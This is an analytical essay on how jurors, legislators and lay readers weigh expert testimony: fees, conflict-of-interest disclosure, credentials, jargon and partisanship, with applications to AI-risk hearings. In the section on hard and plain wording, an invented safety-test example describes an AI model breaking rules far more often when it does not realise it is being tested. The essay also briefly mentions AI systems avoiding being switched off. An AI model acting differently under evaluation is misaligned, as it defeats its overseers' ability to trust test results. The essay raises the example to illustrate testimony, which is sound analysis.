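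The difference in payment between the two sides also matters, because similar fees give jurors no reason to prefer either expert. A lawyer who wants to exploit payment therefore has to make the two sides look different. Ethics Alarms' *The Paid Expert Witness Problem* (2018) discusses a trial in which a lawyer presented his own experts as unpaid and his opponent's as "bought". In a malpractice trial reported by JD Supra, the plaintiff's lawyer instead explained away his own side's payment. He said state law had forced his client to hire an expert just to file the claim, while the defendants, who were doctors, could have relied on their own expertise but had paid someone to agree with them. These accounts show which tactics lawyers expect to work, but they are not evidence that the tactics worked.

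The remaining difference is the clarity of the testimony, which the PCB experiment varied deliberately. Most readers were satisfied with the DNA testimony in the murder case, rating it 5.99 out of 7 on average, so they had little need of other cues. If this explanation is right, payment reduces belief in an expert most when the fee is unusually high, only one side's expert receives it, and the testimony is hard to follow. None of these experiments varied all three conditions at once, so the explanation remains a conjecture, though it fits the results.

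### What jurors say about fees

Jurors from real civil trials generally describe weighing both the expert and the expert's argument, and many also say that the money bothers them. *Will My Expert Witness Appear Biased*, from the litigation consultancy IMS Legal, draws on the firm's interviews with jurors after trials. These jurors tended to be sceptical of any paid expert, often said they had wanted to hear from an independent one, and in many cases thought that the two sides' paid experts "canceled each other out". That view is roughly right if each side searched among several candidates for its expert.

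Such interviews have advantages over experiments because the jurors heard live witnesses for days, sat through cross-examination and had to agree on a verdict with consequences. But jurors can only report what they believe influenced them, and they may be wrong. Chao, Robertson and Yokum describe an experiment in which about 1,000 mock jurors decided the same malpractice case, half of them after reading an article that was highly prejudicial to the doctor. Nine in ten of those readers said the article would not affect their verdict, but the readers were more than twice as likely as the other jurors to find for the plaintiff.

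Those participants denied an influence that was real, but people can just as easily report an influence that did not exist. Most people know they are supposed to be wary of paid witnesses, so a juror may sincerely report distrust after voting exactly as the paid expert recommended. The interviews are therefore good evidence that jurors notice and dislike payment, but poor evidence that it changes verdicts. A consultancy that sells help with expert witnesses also has some interest in reporting that jurors are hard to please.

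In court, an expert's fee usually comes out under cross-examination, and *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* notes that mock-jury results may generalise less well when the materials omit it. According to *Hired Guns*, a law article on criminal trials, courts have been inconsistent about how far lawyers may question experts on their pay and whether they may use the phrase "hired gun" in argument. Juries may therefore differ in whether they hear only the amount of the fee or a closing argument built around it.

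### Disclosure of payment

Outside the courtroom, nobody cross-examines the expert, and people usually learn about payment from a short disclosure, such as a note under a journal article, a phrase in a news story, or the form that witnesses file for hearings in the US House of Representatives. Medical researchers have done most of the research on how these disclosures affect belief, because drug companies pay for so many studies of their own drugs.

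*Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* summarises a 2010 review of 20 articles on financial ties in medicine, most of which found that research participants worried about such ties and wanted to know about them. In the few experiments, disclosing industry money lowered people's trust in the researchers and their view of the research's quality, and larger conflicts lowered trust further. Even so, conflicts of interest did not make patients substantially less likely to enrol in clinical trials.

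Two randomised studies suggest that doctors often react no more strongly to industry funding than lay people do, even though they know about the industry's influence and can read a trial report. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Dutch psychiatrists judged the summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic drug. Disclosing that a company had funded the trial made no difference to how reliable or clinically relevant they thought the results were, although psychiatrists express critical attitudes towards the industry. They read the summary more critically when the drug came out well. Psychiatrists who received visits from drug representatives, or money from drug companies, gave the trial more credit than their colleagues did, and those with more research experience gave it less.

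*Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014) reached a similar result with general practitioners. In a three-arm trial, adding the source of funding or the authors' conflicts of interest to a summary had no large effect on the doctors' confidence in its conclusions, though a small effect remains possible in both cases. If trained readers in a field known for conflicts of interest hardly react to these disclosures, a busy legislator or voter may well react no more strongly.

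Ordinary news readers sometimes miss an expert's disclosed conflict of interest. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three Australian experiments. In the first, 105 psychology students each read 16 very short news articles that quoted a scientist making a claim and then another specialist who called it debatable. In half of the articles, the critic had a conflict of interest, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills or a commitment to a rival theory. Readers who took the conflict into account should have given the critic less weight and the original scientist more.

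Students rated the scientist as slightly more trustworthy when the critic had a stake (6.32 out of 10) than when the critic had none (6.05). The critic's stake also affected how far students believed the claim itself. Two other groups, 110 people recruited online and 105 from the general public, largely ignored the conflict of interest, although all three groups cared whether the critic worked in the right field. Disclosure can't protect readers who don't take it in, and the students answered only about 10.5 of 16 simple questions about the articles correctly, even with unlimited time.

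Disclosure can also mislead people who do take it in. *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’*, a study of how British health professionals declare their interests, describes an American trial in which patients received a letter about their doctors' financial conflicts. The patients felt better able to judge how those conflicts might affect their care, but overall their trust in the doctors did not change. Among those who still remembered the letter three months later, about one in five said they now trusted the doctor more. If a conflict makes advice less reliable, their trust should have fallen, but perhaps they took the admission as a sign of honesty.

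The same article describes experiments by Sah and colleagues with the opposite result. In scenarios that mostly concerned financial advice, people trusted an adviser less after learning of a conflict of interest, even when the adviser's interests matched the client's and the advice was good. In the one medical scenario, disclosure increased trust because it showed that the doctor was giving up a fee by advising against a test. People could use that information to judge the advice, whereas in the financial scenarios they had a reason to be suspicious but no way to work out how suspicious to be.

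A disclosure helps only if the listener discounts the opinion by roughly the right amount. In the safeguards example, a juror who starts at 50 percent should reach 63 if 30 percent of experts say whatever the payer wants. A juror who ignores the disclosure reaches 73, which is 10 points too high. One who disregards the opinion stays at 50, which is 13 points too low, so the juror who looks more careful makes the larger mistake. If the payer has also searched through five such experts for a supporter, the right figure is only 51 percent, and the juror who ignores the disclosure is 22 points too high. A juror told only that the expert was paid can't distinguish these cases.

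### Amount, frequency, source and disclosure

People talk most about the size of an expert's fee, but it seems to sway them only when it is very large and something else about the expert already looks suspicious. The fee is weak evidence, so jurors who ignore an ordinary rate are reasoning well. They go wrong when the fee is very high, because a high fee can attract a better expert, whose opinion deserves more weight. Such an expert is also likely to have strong credentials, and mock jurors stopped listening to experts who combined strong credentials with high pay. Parties who want a jury to believe their expert may therefore do better with a cheaper, less distinguished one, which is a poor incentive for a court that wants the best available advice.

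How often an expert testifies deserves more weight than the fee, and in the two experiments that varied it, jurors did hold frequent testimony against a highly paid expert. But those experiments varied only how often the expert had testified, and a juror needs to know for whom. A neurologist who appears equally often for patients and hospitals has shown more willingness to disappoint either side than one who appears only for hospitals. Frequent testimony may also mean only that lawyers find the witness clear and reliable. Jurors seem to react to how often the expert testifies, which is a cruder measure than for whom, and only when they cannot follow what the expert is saying.

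Who pays an expert, and whether the expert knows it, can matter a great deal to listeners when a trial makes both clear. In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum (2012) showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial with two medical experts. In some versions, one was a blinded expert of the kind Robertson proposes, who formed an opinion without knowing which side was paying. Jurors found that expert more credible, and the odds of a verdict for the side that had one roughly doubled. Both experts were still paid, so jurors can evidently accept a paid witness when the arrangement removes the reason to please the payer.

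Drug trials show why it is harder to say how much the source should matter. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* found that 85 percent of industry-funded trials of biologics, which are drugs made from living cells, met their main goal, compared with 67 percent of other trials. Suppose that half of the drugs work, and that independent trials come out positive for 90 percent of the drugs that work and 44 percent of those that do not. These invented figures reproduce the 67 percent success rate, and they imply that a positive independent trial should raise belief that a drug works from 50 to 67 percent.

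Companies' trials could succeed more often for two reasons. If companies test the same mix of drugs but slant their trials so that some failures become successes, whether or not the drug works, a positive result should raise a reader's confidence that the drug works to only 56 percent. If they run equally honest trials on more promising drugs, about 89 percent of their drugs must work, and a positive result should leave a reader 94 percent confident. Both explanations produce the same gap in success rates, so a reader needs to know why the companies' results look better before deciding whether to discount them. A psychiatrist who ignores a funding disclosure is therefore not necessarily careless.

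Disclosure has the least predictable effect on listeners of the four, and it does not improve the opinion itself. It lowered trust in some experiments, had no effect on trained doctors in others, and made some patients more trusting. It is most useful when it goes beyond the fee or the funder's name and includes facts that help listeners judge selection and influence, such as the share of an expert's past work that came from one side.

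All of these cues also direct attention to greed, which is only one of the ways payment distorts an opinion. In the experiment on adversarial allegiance, experts who were paid the same drifted towards whichever side they thought had hired them. Daniel Murrie, who led the experiment, told Pacific Standard that people talk about hired guns but "nobody thinks they're the hired gun". A juror who looks for a witness with a very high fee and a crowded court calendar will overlook a modestly paid one who has worked with one legal team for a few weeks and sincerely come to share its view of the case.

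## How credentials and difficult testimony work together

In the hired-gun experiments, jurors stopped believing distinguished experts who were also paid very large fees. Leaving pay aside, the theory of central and peripheral processing implies that strong credentials should help most when jurors cannot follow the testimony. The best-known evidence for this is a small experiment that Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel published in *Law and Human Behavior* in 1996 as *Complex scientific testimony*. Its results mostly fit this prediction, but some of the printed figures cannot be right, and the verdicts are much weaker evidence than the researchers thought.

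### The 1996 experiment

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel paid 54 people from around Princeton, New Jersey, to act as jurors. Most had answered a newspaper advertisement, and the rest lived in a retirement community. Their median age was 48 and a third had served on a jury, so they resembled real jurors more than students do. In groups of two to eight, they watched a one-hour video of a trial in which a worker blamed his cancer on PCBs. The defence admitted he had been near the chemicals at work and disputed only whether they had caused the disease. Each side called one professor to testify about the cause, and neither professor faced cross-examination. Each juror then gave a verdict without talking to the others.

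The researchers made four versions of the video, which differed only in the testimony of the plaintiff's expert, a biochemist. In two versions he had degrees from prestigious universities, taught at a similar one, edited a journal and had published 45 articles on cancer. In the other two he had degrees from obscure institutions, taught at a large state university and had published much less. For each set of credentials, he spoke plainly in one version and in jargon in the other. His answers included the ones about liver disease that were used again in the hired-gun research. The defence's expert always had impressive credentials and spoke in jargon, so the plaintiff's expert never had better credentials than he did.

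| Plaintiff's expert | Verdicts for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Complex testimony, strong credentials | 91% | 95.9% |
| Complex testimony, weaker credentials | 64% | 49.2% |
| Simple testimony, strong credentials | 64% | 52.8% |
| Simple testimony, weaker credentials | 83% | 69.6% |

When the testimony was complex, the eminent expert did much better than the one with modest credentials. When it was simple, the expert with modest credentials did better, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The researchers concluded that jurors who could follow the evidence judged it on its content, while the others relied on the expert's credentials.

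That explanation does not account for every result in the table. The eminent expert persuaded jurors far less when he spoke plainly, even though the plain version of his testimony contained slightly better evidence. Their average estimate dropped from 96 percent to 53 percent. The researchers suggest that jurors expect a famous scientist to sound difficult and react badly when he doesn't, but they call this speculation.

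Credentials also made the expert seem more trustworthy, as well as more knowledgeable. In a small preliminary test, people who saw only his qualifications rated his trustworthiness 7.3 out of 10 when his credentials were eminent and 6.1 when they were modest. A long list of publications is some evidence that a scientist knows the subject, but much weaker evidence that he will report the answer honestly when one side is paying him.

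### Checking the figures

The paper reports verdicts as percentages, along with the size of each group and a total of 40 verdicts for the plaintiff. Plaintiff verdicts of 11 out of 12, 10 out of 16, 9 out of 14 and 10 out of 12, in table order, add up to 40 and match the percentages to within two points. By these counts, 7 of the 28 jurors who heard complex testimony voted for the defence, and only one of those seven had heard the eminent expert.

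Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce a split like that. If credentials made no difference, the probability that the eminent expert's 12 jurors would include at most one of the seven defence voters is

[C(16,7) + 12 × C(16,6)] / C(28,7) = 107,536 / 1,184,040 = 0.09,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The paper reports 0.001. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05, and many would also count equally unlikely splits in the other direction, which raises the probability to 0.18. The printed percentages fit 10 out of 11 and 9 out of 14 slightly better, but those counts give 0.14 even before the other direction is included.

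The researchers mainly claimed that credentials matter more when testimony is complex than when it is simple, an effect statisticians call an interaction. The reconstructed counts support that claim, but less strongly than the paper reports. The test statistic is about 4.4 instead of the printed 6.91, and the probability of a result at least that large by chance is about 0.04 instead of less than 0.01. Even these corrected figures may overstate the evidence, because the researchers assigned whole viewing groups to a version of the video, there were only 19 groups, and people who watch a trial together can influence one another without speaking.

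The case for the finding therefore rests more on the jurors' estimates of causation, which differed by 47 points between the two experts who used jargon. Estimates can reveal more than verdicts in a small sample, because a verdict records only which side a juror chose. These figures have problems too, however. Jurors answered in multiples of five, and no 12 such answers can average 95.91, the unrounded figure for the eminent expert with complex testimony. The four averages fit groups of 11, 13, 16 and 12, but the paper lists 12, 16, 14 and 12. Skipped questions can't explain the mismatch, because the third group would have to be larger than listed. The two main test statistics for the estimates also imply effects of different strengths, although either would count as significant.

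Jurors also rated their confidence in the verdict, and the researchers made the rating positive for a plaintiff verdict and negative for a defence verdict. On this scale from −9 to 9, jurors averaged 6.45 when the eminent expert used jargon and 1.28 when the one with modest credentials did. This fits the other results but adds little independent support, because the verdict determines the sign.

There is also little evidence that the jargon stopped jurors from understanding. They averaged 7.27 correct answers on ten true-or-false questions, and scores did not differ between the versions of the video. The researchers thought the scores were too high to show a difference. But a juror who knew only four or five answers and guessed the rest would score about the same. The test may have been too crude to detect a real difference in understanding.

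Credentials probably helped the expert who was hard to follow. The experiment can't show how much they would help in a real trial, where the opposing lawyer would attack them and the jurors would discuss his testimony.

### Larger and later studies

Credentials reliably change what people think of an expert, but their effect on decisions is much less consistent. In all three DNA experiments in *The Message or the Messenger*, mock jurors thought an expert with a PhD had more expertise than one with a bachelor's degree, but the PhD had no significant effect on verdicts. In the last experiment, the researchers also rewrote the testimony for some of the 738 participants so that the expert sounded hesitant and casual but gave the same conclusion and reasons. Average satisfaction with the explanation fell only from 6.06 to 5.67 out of 7, and the rewriting had no significant direct effect on verdicts.

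These results are compatible with the 1996 experiment. Most people were satisfied even with the weaker DNA testimony, and Cooper and his colleagues found no significant benefit from credentials when testimony was easy to follow. A fair test of their claim would need several hundred jurors and testimony that some of them could not follow.

*Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015) varied how knowledgeable an expert appeared on the witness stand. The researchers showed 136 psychology students a five-minute video of a hearing to decide whether a murderer should be executed, in which a forensic psychologist testified that the man was likely to be violent again. In one version, the psychologist had better credentials and more experience, spoke more assertively and knew the case better. Students rated that expert's knowledge at 39.8 out of 50, compared with 36.0 for the other version, but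 they were not significantly more likely to agree that the man was dangerous or to favour the death sentence.

The students also liked the more knowledgeable expert less, rating that expert 35.6 against 39.6 for the other. The researchers suggest that people may feel inferior to someone who knows so much, but that expert also claimed never to have been wrong, as far as he or she knew, which might have put students off. The difference was significant at the looser of the two thresholds the researchers mention, but not at the stricter one. Both experts seemed fairly knowledgeable, neither faced an opponent, and with about 68 students for each expert, the study would often have missed a modest effect on decisions. Still, it suggests that once a court has accepted someone as an expert, a little more knowledge may not matter much.

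A larger experiment, with 425 participants, suggests the same thing. In *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility*, the expert supporting an insanity defence had either a PhD, 20 years' experience and 50 publications, or a master's degree, two years' experience and four publications. Their overall credibility scores were 152 and 149 out of 200, which is no real difference. The less qualified expert won slightly more support for the defence, as mentioned in the discussion of hired guns, but that finding is shaky because it comes from a one-sided test with a p-value of 0.03. A test for a difference in either direction gives about 0.06. Participants' existing attitudes to the insanity defence mattered much more than anything about the witness.

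One careful study did find that an examiner's experience had a strong effect. In *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016), Jonathan Koehler and three colleagues varied a forensic examiner's background and whether anyone had scientifically tested the examiner's method. They first used short written summaries in an online experiment, then ran a more realistic one in which groups of jurors or people eligible for jury service watched a trial about a fingerprint and deliberated. Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors* reports that participants in both experiments gave the evidence more weight when the examiner had long experience. Scientific testing made the evidence seem stronger online but had no effect in the realistic trial.

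This way of weighing evidence is worrying because, as the researchers point out, experience is a poor guide to accuracy in forensic science. Their result also fits the idea that people rely on an expert's standing when they cannot check the work. Although fingerprint comparison sounds simple, jurors can rarely tell by looking at two prints whether the examiner is right. Deliberation did little to change how jurors saw the evidence, but it changed nearly one in five verdicts, almost always from guilty to not guilty.

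Talk about credentials can also help a jury reach a sound decision. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) had groups of mock jurors hear one expert with strong research and another with weak research, then reach a unanimous verdict. Groups were more likely to side with the stronger science when the jurors who already favoured it spent more of their talk on matters such as credentials. Those jurors may have needed arguments that would persuade people who had not followed the research. The researchers did not control what anyone said, so something else about those jurors might explain the result. Still, the study suggests that people can use cues such as credentials to support a good argument, not only as a substitute for one.

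When people have better evidence of expertise than a degree, they also respond to it. *Exploring juror evaluations of expert opinions using the Expert Persuasion Expectancy framework* (2020) reports two experiments, each with more than 400 people, that used an expert report identifying someone from the way they walked. The expert's proven accuracy and the agreement of other experts changed how persuasive the report was, whether it was otherwise strong or weak. Weaker training in the field did not make the strong report significantly less persuasive.

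### Which credentials bear on AI risk

The psychologist Kristy Martire, in *In What Way Are You Qualified?* (2023), separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a witness has training in the general field, and whether that training covers the particular claim. Her example is the film *My Cousin Vinny*, in which a former mechanic admits in court that she is no expert on tyre marks. The lawyer says she will speak only about cars in general, but she then identifies a car from its tyre marks, and hardly anyone in the audience notices the shift. Dentists do something similar in real courts when they testify about bite marks on skin. Studies suggest that expertise is narrow and often does not carry over even to a closely related task.

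A witness on AI risk may cover several specialities in a few minutes, which makes it easy to miss where their expertise ends. Someone who trains large models can speak with authority about how training works, what present systems can do and how hard it would be to change them. Safety researchers, especially those who run experiments, are the people to ask whether a more capable system would deceive its testers. Predicting when such a system will exist takes expertise in forecasting. Lawyers and economists are the people to ask whether a licensing law would make companies more careful or simply protect the largest ones from competition. A witness can be expert in more than one of these subjects, but needs to show it for each.

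Knowledge of machine learning and knowledge of AI safety theory don't always go together. In the survey of 111 AI experts reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, about 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Safety researchers knew the theory better but were slightly less familiar with technical machine-learning concepts. The comparison is rough because only one in ten recipients responded, and the sample included about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. Knowing the terms used in safety research also doesn't prove that its theories are right. The first question on Martire's list for assessing an expert is whether training in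 the field supports claims of this kind at all, and no field has yet shown that its training does so for predictions of human extinction.

Experience building AI systems is also a limited qualification for predicting when they will reach some level of ability. Researchers' forecasts of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most mental work, have changed greatly between surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a median date of 2061 in a 2018 survey and 2047 in a 2023 survey. The change may reflect real progress, but researchers have also long placed such AI 15 to 25 years away. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, specialists are often poor forecasters even in their own subject, and people who forecast well in one area do not always do so in another. A superforecaster's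 record on elections is therefore also an incomplete credential for predicting AI progress.

Awards are the credentials that lay people recognise most easily, but they can be the least useful for judging AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio think AI could endanger civilisation, while LeCun sees almost no risk. The award is evidence that all three made important discoveries about how machines learn, but it gives lay people no reason to prefer one side's view of the danger. Hinton's later Nobel Prize does not help either, because that committee also honoured past research and did not assess his forecasts.

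Lay people can distinguish general expertise from knowledge of a particular case when someone points out the relevant facts. In one of the DNA experiments, participants treated a PhD as a sign of general expertise but thought the technician who had handled the sample knew more about the case than the supervisor who had only read the report. A legislator could make the same distinction between a famous computer scientist and a less famous engineer who had tested the model in question.

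### The same evidence in hard and plain words

Difficult wording can make it hard to tell whether a witness's experience fits the claim. Suppose a researcher gives this invented testimony about a safety test: "We measured evaluation-conditional policy divergence. Across 200 rollouts per condition, violation rates were 1.5 percent under evaluation awareness and 15.5 percent in its absence, which undermines the external validity of pre-deployment compliance estimates."

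In plain words, the same finding would be: "We checked whether the AI behaves better when it realises we are testing it. It broke our rules in 3 of 200 trials when it realised, and in 31 of 200 when it did not. So good results in safety tests may not tell you how it will behave once people are using it."

If the pattern from 1996 holds for AI, listeners who hear the technical version will believe a professor from a famous university more readily than an unknown researcher, and those who hear the plain version will care less about the difference. That is only a prediction, because none of these studies used testimony about AI. A more certain advantage of plain wording is that it lets listeners ask good questions, such as how the researchers knew when the AI had realised it was in a test, and whether they tested the model that the public uses. Few legislators would spot these gaps in the technical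 version. Answering such questions takes experience of designing these tests, which is the credential that matters for this claim.

An expert should not have to drop the numbers to be clear. The two invented versions give the same counts, while the two PCB answers gave different evidence. A witness who drops the numbers to simplify can easily make a finding sound stronger or weaker than it is.

### Technical knowledge and the people who pay for it

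The people who know an advanced model best are often those who built it or tested it before release, and the developer pays most of them. Few universities can afford the computing power needed to train such a model. Developers also hold the internal test results, the training data and the versions of the model that the public never sees. An outside scientist may have better credentials than anyone at the company and still know less about the model. Even a former employee may own shares in the company.

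A lay decision-maker therefore often has to choose between an expert with better information and one with a weaker financial interest. Suppose an independent expert with limited access has the likelihood ratio of 2.67 from the safeguards example, and a developer's engineer who judges honestly has the ratio of 4.5 that the better expert had in that example. The engineer is then the better witness. But if 30 percent of the developer's engineers would say whatever the company wanted, the ratio for an engineer drops to 2.1, and the independent expert's opinion is worth more. The two opinions are worth the same when about 18 percent of the engineers would say what the company wanted.

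These numbers are invented, and a juror can't learn the real share from a degree or job title. A developer could make the choice easier by giving the outsider the same access as the engineer. If that made the outsider as accurate as the engineer, the outsider's opinion would have a ratio of 4.5 without the doubt about the employer's influence. This assumes the developer did not pick an outsider whose answer it could already guess.

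## How partisanship and statements against interest change belief

An engineer at an AI developer is well placed to judge whether the company's model is safe, but has an obvious reason to call it safe and keep quiet about any danger. Most listeners would therefore take a warning from the engineer more seriously than a reassurance. Psychologists have studied this reaction since at least the 1960s. It depends on what listeners think the speaker wants, which they often infer from the speaker's loyalties. The word "partisan" covers several kinds of loyalty.

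### Employer, party and known position

An expert may work for one side of a dispute, as a retained expert does in a lawsuit. An expert may also belong to the listener's political party or the rival one, or have a settled public position on the question itself, as Yampolskiy and LeCun do on human extinction from AI. An expert may have one of these ties without the others. A Democratic juror who hears a Republican economist testify for an AI company could doubt the economist because of their party, their client or their earlier writings.

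An expert who works for a side may have been selected for their views or influenced by that side, which lowers the value of their testimony. A legislator who already knows LeCun's position and hears him dismiss the danger learns his arguments but nothing new from his conclusion, though he may still hold the view for good reasons. An expert's party membership has little to do with whether a model's safeguards work, but it may reveal something about their values, which matter when deciding how much risk to accept in exchange for faster progress.

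### Why a costly statement is strong evidence

A statement against interest loses the speaker money, position or allies. Suppose an AI company would publicly call its model dangerous with probability 0.3 if that were true and 0.03 if it were false, and would otherwise call it safe. The warning has a likelihood ratio of 10, which moves a listener's belief in the danger from 50 to 91 percent. The reassurance lowers it only from 50 to 42 percent, because a company with a dangerous model would also call it safe 70 percent of the time.

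American evidence law uses similar reasoning. Federal courts normally exclude second-hand reports of what someone said outside court. But under Rule 804(b)(3), they can admit a statement by someone who cannot testify if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

Listeners seem to reason in much the same way without doing the arithmetic. Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, explains that they look for the cause of a speaker's position, which could be the speaker's background, pressure from the situation or the facts. If background or pressure already explains the position, listeners attribute it less to the facts. If the speaker goes against that pressure, they assume the facts were compelling.

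The best-known demonstration is an experiment that Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published in 1966. Participants read a newspaper interview in which a habitual criminal argued for either tougher or more lenient courts. Others read the same arguments attributed to a respected public official. When the criminal argued for leniency, he persuaded nobody, and opinion moved slightly the other way. When he argued for tougher courts, he was as persuasive as the official. A textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly attributes the result to people trusting a speaker who can set self-interest aside. The criminal's self-interest was unusually obvious in this experiment.

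Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested the explanation directly in 1978. Their participants read about a small western town whose main industry was polluting a river. The company could either change its waste disposal quickly, at some financial risk, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river permanently. The researchers described the problem so that participants started out neutral. The speaker was a lawyer running for mayor, and his speech always favoured the environment. The researchers varied whether he had previously been linked to industry or to environmental groups, and whether he was addressing company workers or a crowd of environmentalists and business people who depended on tourism.

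The speech was less persuasive when the candidate's background or audience made it predictable. Participants thought a candidate with an environmental past was sincere but had a biased view of the facts, which Wood calls a knowledge bias. They thought a candidate who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear was insincere, which she calls a reporting bias.

Both biases occur among paid experts. A hired gun has a reporting bias, while adversarial allegiance looks more like a knowledge bias, since the psychologists in Murrie's experiment did not notice it in themselves. Participants in the 1978 study were right to discount the candidate who was sincere but predictable.

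Wood lists nine earlier studies in which speakers who defied expectations generally seemed more honest and persuaded more people. It is less certain that being predictable hurts a speaker. In a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, a predictable speaker lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as one about whom listeners had no expectations.

Surprise may also stop helping when the claim is too extreme. Wood argues that listeners who find a position unacceptable may doubt that the facts led the speaker to it, and will look for another cause. If so, an AI scientist who unexpectedly predicts human extinction may gain little credibility with people who think the idea absurd, because they can attribute the prediction to eccentricity or a wish for attention. The same scientist might gain much more by warning of a serious cyberattack.

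The effect of a statement against interest may also wear off. Insiders who gave up money or jobs to speak about AI were speaking against their interest when they left, but everyone expects their later warnings. Their sacrifice still shows that they believed the warning at the time, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would now admit to being wrong.

### One résumé, two judgements

The candidate's listeners had no prior opinion about the river. People who do have an opinion on an issue may use it to decide who counts as an expert. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) tested this in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* with 1,500 American adults, whom they grouped by values instead of party. Hierarchical individualists respect rank and dislike interference with private enterprise, while egalitarian communitarians favour equality and collective responsibility.

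Participants imagined that a friend planned to read a book about a disputed risk and wanted to know whether its author seemed a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. The topics were climate change, nuclear waste and laws that let people carry concealed handguns. The invented author always had a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers varied only the position he took in an excerpt from the book.

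When the climate author wrote that human activity was causing global warming, 88 percent of egalitarian communitarians but only 23 percent of hierarchical individualists agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. When he wrote that the evidence was too weak to be sure, hierarchical individualists were more likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept him as an expert.

An elite résumé therefore did little to win over readers when the author's conclusion conflicted with their values. Kahan and colleagues argue that this bias also distorts people's idea of what most scientists think. People who mainly recognise as experts those who agree with them will sincerely report that the experts agree with them. Goldman's advice to count the experts on each side would not help them, because the bias affects whom they count as an expert.

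### Bias or reasonable use of prior belief

Participants with different values tend to start with different beliefs about the facts, and those beliefs alone can produce different judgements of the same author. Kahan's results may therefore not be due to motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards the conclusion they want. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object to inferring motivated reasoning from experiments in which identical methods lead to politically welcome or unwelcome conclusions. Kahan's experiment has the same form, but holds an author's résumé constant instead of the methods.

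Suppose two readers see the résumé and are both 80 percent sure that the author is reliable, meaning that he gets such questions right 90 percent of the time. An unreliable author would be right half the time. One reader is already 90 percent confident that humans are warming the climate, and the other is 10 percent confident. The author then says that humans are warming the climate.

The first reader expects a reliable author to say this with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. The second expects it with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. Their belief that the author is reliable should therefore become

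0.8 × 0.82 / (0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.87 for the first reader, and

0.8 × 0.18 / (0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.59 for the second.

If each calls the author an expert only when at least 70 percent sure, the first will accept him and the second will reject him, though neither has reasoned badly. Most people judge a stranger who says the moon landings were fake in the same way.

The sceptical reader should still learn something from the author. Given the reader's initial opinion of the author, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6, which should raise the reader's belief in human-caused warming from 10 percent to 34 percent. A reader who first marks the author down to 59 percent for disagreeing, and then uses that lower figure to discount the statement, reaches only 24 percent because the same prior belief has been used twice. A reader who decides that the author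 is no expert and ignores him stays at 10 percent. Kahan and colleagues measured whether people accepted the author, which does not distinguish these three sceptics.

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, point out that someone who wants only the truth may reject a climate report because they generally distrust climate scientists. Someone who wants a particular answer may reject the same report, and the data would look the same in both cases. The first person might listen to a source they trust, while the second would find a reason to reject that source too.

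Reasoning honestly doesn't guarantee a true belief either. Druckman and McGrath cite an experiment in which a climate conspiracy video made both liberals and conservatives less likely to believe that scientists agree about climate change. If the sceptic's 10 percent came from such videos, careful updating will still leave that person far from the truth.

A better test asks some people to judge the quality of a study before they know whether its result suits their politics, and others to judge it afterwards. *Of preferences and priors* reports four such studies with 4,010 participants. The earlier judgements serve as a benchmark for the later ones. A gap between the two groups could still come from prior belief, so the researchers also modelled participants' preferences and beliefs separately. The method would suit research on AI experts, since people could rate an expert's credentials before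 learning whether the expert fears a catastrophe.

### Party cues and the effect of arguing

Little and Nunnari got around the problem another way, by varying the order in which people saw the evidence. Someone who updates correctly multiplies the same likelihood ratios in any order, so the order should not affect their final belief. If a party label makes people twist what they read next, it should have more effect when it comes first. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (2025), they showed Americans real ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. They varied which party's endorsements people saw and whether those came before or after the reasons for and against.

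An endorsement from a participant's own party influenced voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in favour did, but its influence was no greater when it came first. People seem to have treated the endorsement as information about whether they would like the proposal, and to have read the reasons much as they would have without it.

The result changed when participants had to write an argument for a side the researchers had randomly assigned them. Those who learned their side after seeing the information were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for the proposition if they had argued for it than if they had argued against it. The difference was nearly 12 percent when participants knew their side beforehand. The experiment mentioned no parties, so having a case to make was enough to bias how people read the evidence.

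This may help explain adversarial allegiance, since Murrie's psychologists knew their side before they scored the files. A blinded expert forms an opinion before learning which side is paying, and that order produced the smaller shift here. The finding is also relevant to listeners. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists, who spend their time arguing, may be more prone to motivated reasoning than voters. A legislator defending a bill at a hearing may therefore weigh an expert less fairly than a juror who only has to listen.

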